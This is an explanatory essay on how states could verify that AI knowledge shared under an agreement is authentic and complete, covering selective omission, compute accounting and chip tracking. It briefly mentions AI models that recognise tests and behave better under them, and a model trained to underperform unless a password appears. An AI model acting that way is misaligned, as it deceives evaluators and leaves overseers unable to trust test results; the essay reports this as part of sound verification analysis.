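# Verifying that AI knowledge shared between states is authentic and complete

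## What it means for shared AI knowledge to be authentic and complete

States sometimes agree to share knowledge about a technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a likely subject for such agreements. The knowledge may be research findings, training methods, safety techniques or warnings of hazards. Verification is whatever the receiving state does to judge whether the sending state has kept its word. The receiving state wants to know whether the knowledge is genuine and whether the sending state withheld any of it. The sending state limits how much checking it will allow because it worries that its knowledge will leak or be used for a purpose it never agreed to.

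Suppose state A promises to share with state B all its research on AI models that can tell when they are being tested and behave better under test than in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A then delivers 200 reports, each describing an experiment, the model tested and the result. To establish that the reports are authentic, B has to find out whether A's researchers ran these experiments and got these results. To establish that the set is complete, B has to find out whether A has withheld any other research on this hazard.

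### Two definitions and what they leave out

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a survey of how states could check one another's compliance with agreements on AI, defines the terms for B's two tasks. Knowledge is authentic if it is "true to the extent known by the sending institution" and if that institution produced or summarised it by a process both sides agreed on. It is complete if the sender is withholding nothing relevant in violation of the agreement.

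Both definitions are less demanding than they may seem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks whether a state's declaration, its formal statement of what it has and does, is correct and complete. Harack and colleagues keep "complete" but replace "correct" with "authentic", because some agreements will cover information that nobody yet knows to be correct. This suits AI knowledge better. Inspectors can weigh the material listed in a nuclear declaration, but a report that some training method makes models cheat less is a research finding, and honest findings often turn out to be wrong. A forecast of next year's risks is not yet right or wrong. If the treaty required correctness, A would be in breach every time one of its laboratories made a mistake, so a cautious A would send only the results it was surest of. The drawback of requiring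 authenticity instead is that it depends partly on what the sender believed. B can test whether a result holds, but it is harder to establish whether A knew that it did not.

A delivery is complete if it contains everything A promised to send, which may be much less than everything A knows. Completeness therefore depends on how the promise is worded. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) gives an example of a loose promise. At the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, participants committed to sharing research findings and test results "as appropriate". Under that wording, hardly any omission could count as a breach. A promise to share "all research on models that recognise tests" is far stricter, but the parties must still agree on what that covers. It might or might not include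 a study of models that flatter their users, or an experiment on something else in which a researcher happened to notice test recognition. A could leave out both in good faith.

What B most needs to check also varies with the kind of knowledge. Harack and colleagues distinguish four kinds of transfer:

- Research: for instance, an agreement that all findings in a particular category go to the other side's safety institute. The 200 reports are of this kind.
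- Knowledge of risks and opportunities, such as newly discovered hazards. The precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, and it is partly a warning, since states have failed to report consistently during major health incidents.
- AI development knowledge, meant to help the receiving state build AI better or faster. It takes in practical expertise as well as research.
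- Safety-enhancing technology. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both sides stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about nuclear weapons. Completeness matters little for a device like this, because the receiving state mostly cares whether it works, and a few missing notes do little harm if it does. It matters more for research, and it provides nearly all the value of hazard warnings, because the one warning the sending state withholds may be the one the receiving state needed.

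### What there is to share

Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure, but most AI knowledge is bulkier and less tidy.

A modern AI system is built around a network of simple connected units. The model weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. To train the model, developers collect and clean a huge body of text and other data, then run it through the network for weeks or months while a procedure adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the calculation they can do are both called compute. Developers then train the model further on narrower tasks and build the finished model into a product.

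Every step yields something that another state might want. This includes the algorithms that turn data into a model, the code that carries them out, and training settings such as how far to move the weights at each adjustment. It also includes the data recipe, which specifies which sources to use, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained one of its open models, shows why recipes are valuable. It reports that training on a vast archive of scientific papers does not produce better models and can make small ones worse, although one would expect such papers to be excellent training material. Reasoning alone would not have revealed this, and the playbook recommends trying each change in a small test run before relying on it.

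Many such runs lead nowhere. Failed experiments are knowledge too, since they spare the next team the same expense, but written accounts tend to omit them. Hugging Face complains that published research reports "only show what worked". Lewis Tunstall, a scientist at the company, writes in a lecture abstract on a CERN site that most of the decisions that really mattered never reach the final paper. If the reports B receives contain no dead ends, the sender might be hiding something, or might just be writing the way researchers usually do.

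Once a model exists, its developers and sometimes governments test it, which produces evaluation results, and when something goes wrong they may write incident reports. States will share some of these things more readily than others. Thurnherr sorts them by how freely the British and American institutes should share them with the rest of the network. Thurnherr considers evaluation standards and definitions of an incident safe to share by default, and the results of tests on a released model a grey area. Weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets should be shared only with a trusted ally, and only for a special reason. This is partly because of money. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training a commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars, which gives owners a strong incentive to keep the weights from leaking.

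Nearly everything on this list is a file or could become one. Code, settings, logs and weights all copy exactly. But people still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so B could run A's model on its own chips and learn very little from the weights about how A made it.

Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice, is hard to write down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". An engineer may glance at the record of a training run and suspect a fault in the data without being able to say why. Hugging Face describes training models as learning by doing, and says that teams that do it more often improve faster. It is uncertain how much the lack of such knowledge matters for AI. For nuclear weapons, the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*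 concludes that a programme without it will probably not stop, but will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

If AI development is similar, B could receive every document A possesses and still struggle to use them. That would not make the delivery incomplete in the sense defined above, unless A had also promised training or visits by its engineers. But when B cannot make a method work, A can always blame B's inexperience, and B will find it hard to show otherwise.

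### Why completeness is harder to show than authenticity

A single demonstration can be enough to prove that something exists. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it in front of witnesses, and Harack and colleagues point out that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. Showing that no team anywhere in the country is doing a certain kind of work is much harder. A state's claim that it has no further reports on a hazard is hard to prove for the same reason, because it covers every office, server and notebook in the state.

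Repeating experiments can expose invented reports, but it generally does not reveal missing ones. If A invented ten of the 200 reports and B repeats twenty of the experiments, chosen at random, the chance that at least one invented report is among them is about 66 per cent. The chance rises to about 95 per cent if B repeats fifty. Repeating all 200 is certain to expose the invented reports, provided that repeating an experiment can distinguish a real result from an invented one. But if A invented nothing and withheld sixty other reports, B could repeat all 200 experiments, find every one sound, and be no closer to discovering the sixty. The exception would be a slip by A, such as leaving in a reference to a study that is not in the set.

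Leaving out those sixty can mislead B even when every report it reads is genuine. If all the experiments were trials of one technique for catching models that behave differently under test, and it worked in the 200 and failed in the sixty, B will conclude that the technique has never failed. Its real success rate is 200 out of 260, or 77 per cent, so B will trust a safeguard that misses nearly a quarter of the cases.

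It does not follow that B can have no evidence of completeness. A search that would probably have found hidden work, and did not, is evidence that there is none. Let *h* be the probability that B gives at the outset to A's hiding something, and let *d* be the chance that a search would uncover hidden work if it existed. If the search finds nothing, and B updates by Bayes' rule, the probability falls to

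*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

If B starts with a probability of one half that A is hiding work, a search with an 80 per cent chance of finding it (*d* = 0.8) lowers that probability to about 17 per cent when it finds nothing. Rereading the delivered reports has a *d* of almost 0, so it leaves the probability at about one half. Only a search with *d* = 1 would lower it to zero, and for that B would need to know every place where hidden work could be. In practice B does not know *d* very well, because it depends on how good A is at hiding things. B's confidence that the shared knowledge is complete is therefore a matter of degree, and B has to partly guess the degree.

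### Four ways a delivery can fail

B's response to a faulty delivery should depend on how the fault arose. The clearest case is fabrication, in which someone in A invents or alters a result and presents it as real, perhaps to misdirect B's research or to make A's models look safer than they are. A laboratory may also deceive its own ministry, which then forwards the result in good faith. Read literally, the definition might still count that result as authentic, because authenticity depends on what the "sending institution" knew. A treaty would have to say whether the "sending institution" is the ministry or the laboratory.

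An honest error can look the same as a fabrication from outside. Hugging Face had to restart the training of its model SmolLM3 after one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook, the team had split the model across several chips and accidentally given every part the same random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. The model still learned, but less well than it should have, and the team caught the fault because it was comparing progress with a smaller, older model. Without that comparison, it might have finished the run and sincerely reported a disappointing result, which would have been authentic but misleading. If B repeats an experiment and gets a different answer, the cause is a fabrication, an honest error of this kind, or B's own mistake, and B cannot tell which from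 the repetition alone.

Selective omission can mislead even when every reported result is true. The best records of it come from medicine, because companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must give the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials, published or not. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares the FDA's files with the medical journals. For vilazodone, an antidepressant approved in 2011, the files held seven trials, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who had read every published trial would have seen no negative results.

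Vilazodone was an extreme case of a general pattern. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that 38 of 74 trials of older antidepressants were positive, and that all but one of those reached the journals. Turner and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of the negative trials appeared in print as negative. Some of the others never appeared, and some appeared with a favourable result moved to the front, so results can be obscured within a report as well as by withholding the whole report. For four newer drugs, the share of negative trials published as negative rose to 47 per cent, but the published articles still made the drugs look about a fifth more effective than the complete files did. Turner and colleagues could measure this because the FDA held a full list of trials, but B has no such list for state A.

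AI developers have done something similar. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would still tend to be about two standard deviations above the true value, so a genuine score would overstate the model's ability. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, though they drew on records of about two million comparisons. It is hard to say how often governments would do the same, but a government trying to excuse a dangerous model would have at least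 as strong a motive as a company with products to sell.

The last failure is that a government may not know what its own laboratories know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. A minister in A could sincerely sign a statement that the 200 reports are complete while a company holds forty more. The agreement with B might make this more likely. Thurnherr warns that companies may tell their national institute less if it shares their information too widely, and that an institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. Whether the forty missing reports are a breach depends on whom the promise binds. Nuclear safeguards agreements cover all material in peaceful use on a state's territory, whoever holds it. An AI agreement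 with the same scope would put A in breach even if no official had lied. If the agreement covered only what the government itself held, A would not be in breach, and B would still not know about the missing reports.

### Three views of what can be verified

How far B can overcome these difficulties is disputed. Harack and colleagues think a receiving state can often check authenticity, for example by repeating results or questioning key staff, but that completeness may be impossible to prove in some fields.

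Tracking A's compute could help B detect large omissions from A's declaration, but could miss smaller ones. AI research needs chips, and a state has a limited number of them. If B could compare A's total compute with the amount used for declared work, the difference would limit the scale of any undeclared research, meaning relevant work that A's declaration should have covered but omits. However, some important research needs very little compute. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard high-end AI chip. Scher judges clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

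The remaining view is that states should begin without proof, sharing knowledge that helps both sides and that they lose little by giving away, then decide whether to share more based on each other's conduct. The permissive action link is the natural precedent. Bucknall and colleagues attribute such sharing to the sender's self-interest. That self-interest gives the receiving state some reason to believe what it gets, even when it cannot inspect the source.

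These views differ on four questions. The first is whether a receiving state can find false knowledge by testing it. If it mostly cannot, even the modest claim about authenticity is doubtful. The second is whether anyone can find research that a state never declared. The argument from compute depends on the answer, and in particular on how much useful work fits on a few chips. The third is what happened when states had to disclose everything in the past, especially in the nuclear field. If inspectors did come to trust declarations they had once had reason to doubt, verifying completeness is less hopeless than the difficulty of proving a negative suggests. The fourth is whether a state can open its records without revealing its secrets. If it cannot, few states will agree to the access that checking requires, and receiving states will have to rely mostly on trust.

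## The view that authenticity can be checked but completeness may be beyond proof

In their survey, Harack and colleagues assume that the sending state tries to demonstrate its compliance while looking for ways around the checks, and that it will cheat if it thinks it can get away with it. They argue that even a sender like this gives the receiving state something to check whenever it declares anything. Each of A's 200 reports contains a definite claim that B can investigate, whereas research that A withholds comes with no such claim.

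### Four ways to check authenticity

The most reliable check is for B to repeat an experiment or follow a proof line by line, which requires no trust in anyone in A. Harack and colleagues consider this robust only in some domains. B cannot repeat an accident that A describes, for example. They add that some results would cost too much to check even where a check exists. B's ability to check a result also depends heavily on what A sends with it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that nobody can reproduce a claim if its makers withhold the code.

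B can also question the people who did the work. Someone who ran an experiment should be able to explain why the team chose one setting over another. This can work when the stakes are low, but when they are high, A can keep anyone who witnessed a deception away from B, or employ only loyal people. A treaty might oblige A's staff to tell the truth, but that alone gives B little reason to think they will.

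A third possibility is to check how A produced the reports. Suppose A's laboratories log every experiment automatically, and A compiles its reports from the logs. If B can inspect the logging system, it can compare each report with the matching log entry. This may matter more than Harack and colleagues suggest. They define authenticity partly by what the sender knew, yet they exclude agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions from their survey, because nobody can verify them. B can't directly verify what A believed about a result, so in practice it has to check the process and infer the belief. But A might filter or alter the records before B sees them, so B would have to verify the whole system and not just the part it reads. Access that deep could expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, unless the check conceals them.

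Lastly, B can compare the reports with what its own intelligence services or friendly states know. Harack and colleagues do not expect intelligence to be reliable here. A satellite can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Spies and cyberattacks may reveal more, until A changes its security practices. If B catches A in a lie, B may have to keep quiet, because an accusation could reveal its source. Friendly states can help only if they have evidence of their own, not just the same 200 reports from A.

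None of these checks would have helped Pakistan when Washington was deciding whether to offer it devices for keeping nuclear weapons under control. The aim was to make the Pakistani arsenal safer, but leaders in Islamabad feared that the Americans could also use the devices to stop them from firing their own weapons. No method available at the time could settle that doubt. Tests could presumably have shown that a device did what the Americans promised, but it would have been harder to show that it did nothing else, which is a negative claim. The case therefore blurs the line between authenticity and completeness. Shared AI models could raise the same problem. Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could train a model to perform poorly unless a query contains a particular password. B could test such a model for months without finding the password. Harack and colleagues' confidence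 about authenticity therefore seems better founded for reports of experiments than for working models or code.

### Two ways to support a claim of completeness

Harack and colleagues offer two general approaches to verifying completeness. In one, A shows that its reports draw on every place the knowledge could come from. They imagine that all research of a given type takes place in specific facilities, a limited number of people do it, and a transmission system gives B credible assurance that everything relevant gets through. If those conditions hold, B has something close to proof.

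It is hard to verify that A has shared all its results, because even if A opens its six declared laboratories completely, B must still satisfy itself that there is no seventh. B must also satisfy itself that A has no second, secret transmission system. A treaty can make this somewhat easier by changing what counts as a breach. The 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons required each side to broadcast the data from its missile flight tests openly, so encrypting those data was itself a violation. Similarly, A could promise to do research on test recognition only in the six laboratories. If B then found such research anywhere else, it could accuse A of a breach without having to show that A had withheld the results.

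The other approach is for A to supply several kinds of evidence that it would find hard to falsify together. Suppose that, besides the reports, B asks for staff records of who worked on what, logs of the chips that each project used, and a list of what the researchers published. Suppose also that a typical experiment takes one person two months and uses 500 chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip running for an hour. The 200 reports should then account for about 400 months of work and 100,000 chip-hours. If A ran another sixty experiments and withheld them, accurate records would show about 520 months and 130,000 chip-hours, both 30 per cent more than the reports account for.

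To hide the sixty, A must account in some other way for 120 person-months of work (ten people for a year) and 30,000 chip-hours. It could record that the ten were working on speech recognition, but then the chip logs would have to be consistent with that work, and B might wonder why ten specialists had published nothing on the subject. Scher suggests a check of this kind for AI companies, in which inspectors compare internal records with released products. The method is fairly coarse, however, because experiments vary in the labour and computing they need. If B can estimate the effort behind 200 reports only to within 10 per cent, about twenty missing reports could go undetected.

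Harack and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simple calculation. If A has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, and the two are independent, its chance of getting past both is

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. Nearly everything here depends on independence. If a single ministry compiles both the staff records and the chip logs, an official who can falsify one can probably falsify the other to match. At worst, any deception that beats the stricter check also beats the looser one. A's chance of success is then 5 per cent, and the looser check has contributed nothing. B should therefore prefer evidence that different people control, such as papers in foreign journals and logs from equipment that B has inspected. It will not always get it, because each additional kind of evidence may also reveal more than A wants to show. Staff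 records, for example, would tell B who A's best researchers are.

A more serious problem is work that never enters the records. Eight chips can supply 30,000 chip-hours in a little over five months, and Scher considers clusters of roughly that size effectively undetectable. If A put ten researchers and eight chips in an unmarked building and left both out of its records, the remaining records would be accurate and consistent with one another. The 1 per cent figure applies only to hidden work that leaves traces in both sets of records. Staff records may also become less useful with time, because copies of a model do not appear on a payroll and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

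### "Yes, with political limitations"

Given all this, it is surprising that Harack and colleagues rate knowledge-sharing agreements as verifiable today. Their summary table lists the answer as "Yes, with political limitations", both for today and for five years from now, assuming serious effort in between. According to a note, the limitation is that the sending state must be willing to tolerate the risk that B will misuse the knowledge. The rating does not mention completeness, although they write in the same survey that it may be impossible to verify in some domains.

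The two statements are compatible only because Harack and colleagues don't use "verifiable" to mean certain. They point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who testified in 1988 about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union. He said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but judged that the treaty's layers of procedures would be enough. In their conclusion, Harack and colleagues call knowledge-sharing agreements "at least moderately verifiable", which reflects their view better than the "yes" in the table.

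The rating is also a comparison with the past. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a summary by the team behind the survey, agreements of this kind are roughly as verifiable as their historical analogues. How reassuring that is depends on the analogue. The table's example is an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, and its analogue is the International Health Regulations, under which reporting has been patchy. This is also the kind of agreement in which a single omission can do the most harm. The "yes" is therefore hard to defend for this example, unless it means only that B can check the warnings it does receive.

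### Listing what A must share

If B cannot search everywhere, a promise to share a narrow, listed set of research is easier to check than a promise to share "all relevant research". Two points from Harack and colleagues support this. They attribute the rather high certainty that the INF Treaty achieved to years of detailed negotiation and a tight focus on one kind of activity. They also recommend building agreements around declarations, because B then needs to find only a discrepancy with what A declared.

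Nuclear safeguards already include a list of this kind for research. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the standard text for a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, requires a state to describe and locate its research on the nuclear fuel cycle. This includes research that involves no nuclear material, where inspectors have no material to measure. The protocol defines "fuel cycle" research by seven listed subjects, such as enrichment, reactors and the reprocessing of used fuel. The state must update its declaration every year, and if nothing has changed it must say so. A state that has started a new project therefore has to either declare it or make a false statement. Inspectors can ask to visit declared locations to resolve questions about completeness.

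A and B could write something similar. Instead of "all research on models that recognise tests", A might promise to share every experiment run at six named laboratories since January 2026 that measured whether a model could tell a test from real use, whatever the result. The laboratories could also have to register each experiment before running it. Scher proposes registration as a way to police banned research, partly because a researcher who bypasses the register can hardly claim it was an accident. Here, registration would give B the list of experiments it otherwise lacks. If the register has 260 entries and B has 200 reports, B knows 60 are missing and can ask for them by number.

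The obvious objection is that A and B would choose what to share by how easy it is to check, and leave out what matters most. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the conditions under which states might relax limits on AI. The less ambiguous a condition is, the less accurately it tends to track what the parties care about. A list also encourages work that falls just outside it. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Nvidia designed new chips specifically for the Chinese market, and a laboratory could redesign or relabel an experiment with much less effort. A also helps to write the list and knows what it has already discovered, so it can argue for definitions that exclude whatever it most wants to keep to itself, and B may not notice.

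This is a good objection to a treaty that contains only the list. It is less persuasive as an argument for the broad promise, because broad wording does not bring the missing research to B and makes the omission harder to prove. States can also combine the two. Under the IAEA protocol, a state has a firm duty to declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. For research outside its control, it must make "every reasonable effort", but only on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes. The objection still has some force, because a private reactor project falls outside even that weaker duty, but the state has promised more than inspectors can firmly hold it to.

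A can also say what it is leaving out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who cannot release everything should list the items they withhold, justify each one, and state when they will reconsider. A might tell B that it is withholding eleven studies because they describe how to defeat a safeguard. B would then know roughly what it was missing. A's list might itself be incomplete, but A would have to lie to conceal a study it could otherwise have left unmentioned. B could also press for some of the eleven when the parties next revised the agreement. Harack and colleagues expect revision to be necessary, as it was in nuclear arms control.

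These remedies work better for research than for warnings, since no list can name a hazard that nobody has discovered. Drafters can partly solve this by listing types of event instead of topics. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities as examples of what a sharing system might cover. It also recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. That seems right for a warning, which loses much of its value if A spends six months checking that it is complete. But B then has to act on the warnings it gets without knowing how many A has withheld.

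## The view that accounting for computing power can limit what stays undeclared

Lists and registers help B only with work that A's laboratories admit to doing. Some verification specialists would therefore start with A's hardware, an approach they call compute accounting. Although B cannot count the findings A has withheld, it may be able to count A's chips and find out what most of them were doing. Any hidden work that needed chips must then have run on the rest.

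### Why chips are easier to count than knowledge

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared the main inputs to AI and judged that inspectors could best account for high-end AI chips. They wanted an input bulky enough to find and specialised enough that inspectors would not have to pry into unrelated business, and chips did best on both criteria. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. A large data centre's electricity supply is hard to hide, but homes and factories use electricity too.

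The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly argues that training an advanced model requires a great deal of compute, an amount that has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. A chip is in one place at a time and its owner can withhold it, whereas anyone who has seen an algorithm can copy it. The brief also notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. They consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible at present. Nearly all of A's chips must therefore have come from a few companies, whose records B might be able to see.

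Baker and colleagues were writing about rules on how states develop and use AI, such as a duty to test powerful models before releasing them, rather than about shared knowledge. But most of their argument also applies to shared knowledge, because a large hidden research project needs chips just as much as a hidden forbidden model does.

### Declared work, known data centres and hidden chips

Under their scheme, A would declare which large groups of chips it owns and what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues then split B's task, starting from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations:

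- B verifies what A has declared. If A says that 5,000 chips spent March training a certain model, B might have randomly chosen parts of that training repeated on secure chips to see whether the results match.
- B verifies that the data centres it knows about have no undeclared uses.
- B verifies that A has no hidden data centres, and no large collection of chips scattered over many small sites.

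If all of this succeeds, A has no computing power left for large undeclared work. Baker and colleagues use "large" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They deliberately leave out smaller work, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users and partly because small violations would be hard to tell from measurement errors.

B can't make up for neglecting one of these tasks by doing another very well. Suppose B would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time and an undeclared use of a known data centre 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent. A will build the hidden data centre, so B's real chance of catching A is 30 per cent.

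B can also use the declarations to look for missing reports, a use that Baker and colleagues had no reason to discuss. If A declares that it used 2,000 chips for a month on models that recognise tests, and none of the 200 reports mentions such a project, B can ask for the results. For large projects, a declaration of compute could serve much the same purpose as a register of experiments.

### A worked example

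Suppose B believes that A holds 1,000,000 chips, give or take 10 per cent, and that they are all equally fast. A accounts for 920,000. Since A might hold as many as 1,100,000, up to 180,000 are unexplained. If *N* is B's estimate of the total, *e* is the margin of error and *D* is the number A has accounted for, the most that A could be hiding is

*N*(1 + *e*) − *D*.

The limit tightens as B gets to know the total better:

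| Margin of error in B's estimate | Fewest unexplained chips | Most unexplained chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0 | 180,000 |
| 5 per cent | 30,000 | 130,000 |
| 2 per cent | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| None | 80,000 | 80,000 |

With a 10 per cent margin, B has no grounds for complaint, because A might own only 920,000 chips and have accounted for all of them. With a 5 per cent margin, B knows that at least 30,000 chips are missing from A's account and can demand an explanation. There may be an innocent one, for example that the chips have broken down or are sitting in a warehouse.

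The ceiling cannot fall below 80,000 unless A accounts for more chips, however accurate B's estimate is. Lowering it to 10,000 would require B to know the total to within half a per cent and A to account for 995,000 chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this data, think that much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million, and they treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million is only 5 per cent of the world's chips, a small gap for a tally based on public information, but it is also as many chips as A owns in the example. The gaps are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because smuggling makes the count least certain for the states that buy on the black market. *Should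 We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

### Finding out what the known chips did

The 180,000 figure assumes that the 920,000 declared chips did only what A says they did. To check that, B has to measure calculation as well as hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula, as a way for cloud companies to report each customer's use:

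compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips.

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, causes most of the difficulty. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. They propose, among other things, that B calculate from the declared job how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed.

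Suppose A declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is what A's logs show. But B believes that a competent team would reach 50 per cent and finish in 5.6 million. The difference of roughly 1.4 million chip-hours is enough to run 950 chips for two months. A may have used that time for something it did not declare, or its code may be inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could help A reach the expected efficiency. They concede that this would be a transfer of technology, and in a knowledge-sharing agreement it would go from the state receiving knowledge to the state sharing it.

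B could also measure the electricity that the chips draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for the kind of arithmetic declared. For the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the fraction was 1.16 in the worst case. On that bound, a meter alone cannot rule out hidden work larger than that capacity, because the amount of calculation per unit of electricity varies and the operator has some control over it. When the verifier had other powers as well, such as repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the fraction fell as low as 0.059.

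If that best figure held for all 920,000 declared chips, A could still hide the work of about 54,000 chips inside data centres B knows about. The ceiling in the example would rise from 180,000 to 234,000, and a perfect count of A's chips would lower it only to 134,000.

### What B learns from a ceiling

B cannot tell from the ceiling what the unexplained chips did or how much any hidden results matter. The chips may have sat idle, run weather forecasts, or been used to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

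Even so, a ceiling covers research that a list of topics can't, including subjects that nobody thought to put in the treaty and projects that A's government doesn't know about. A company's chips count towards A's total even if the government doesn't know what they are for. This is probably the best argument for the method, because a false statement about research reports is hard to catch when the minister who signs it believes it, but 50,000 chips remain in a supplier's sales records whatever the minister believes.

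How much the ceiling reassures B depends on its size. If 234,000 chips are unexplained, A could be hiding the training of an entire leading model. With 10,000 unexplained, that would be much less likely. But no realistic ceiling would let B detect that sixty smaller experiments are missing. At 500 chip-hours per experiment, the figure used earlier for the 200 reports, 180,000 chips could run about three million experiments in a year.

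As algorithms become more efficient, A can do more with the same number of unexplained chips, so a limit that seemed safe when the treaty was signed may not be safe three years later. A might also rent chips abroad, a loophole that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions. A count of the chips A owns would not include these, so B would need cooperation from the states that host them.

### Six approaches that could back one another up

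No single instrument has to do all this work. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches and argue that each, if fully developed, could cover the whole task:

- Security features built into AI chips could make each chip keep a signed record of what it ran. This would give B the most direct view of the calculations, although A's own chips would then be giving evidence about A.
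- Network taps, separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips, would let B compare the traffic with the declared work without relying on those chips. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chip.
- Analogue sensors would measure things such as power and temperature from outside, and B would combine the readings with repeated samples of the declared work. They can be added to existing data centres, but their margins of error are wide.
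- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe way to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that A should regularly send employees to an office that B guards, so that A could not tell which of them had something to report.
- Interviews might expose people who never meant to reveal anything, because a group that has agreed on a lie has to tell it consistently.
- National intelligence agencies could look for violations without A's cooperation.

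The approaches that rely on people also protect the technical ones. To defeat a security feature, A needs engineers who can find its flaws or tamper with the chips, and any of them might reveal the work. Large AI projects employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a modest hidden project would need far fewer people, and A would choose them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues accept that the effectiveness of all three personnel-based approaches is unclear.

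### Inspectors first, better technology later

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focus more on what states could do soon. They argue that where the ideal technology does not exist, physical access can often take its place. Inspectors could visit A's data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the work, states could start doing this almost immediately.

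Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so A could avoid building anything conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a site with around 10,000 high-end chips, mainly by its cooling equipment, but that a site a tenth of that size looks much like a hospital or a supermarket. This supports tracking chips from the factory, which is easier than finding them later.

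In the future, chips might report their positions. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. The weak point is the secret digital key the chip uses to prove its identity. If A extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

For the chips that B has located, Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of its activity. A verifier would confirm the entries, partly by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and then check that the unaccounted chip-hours were too few for a violation. They also favour restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, sufficient for sending answers to users but too slow for taking part efficiently in a large training run. B could verify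 that limit without seeing any of A's code. The limit would help to rule out a large hidden model, though 128 well-connected chips are enough for many experiments.

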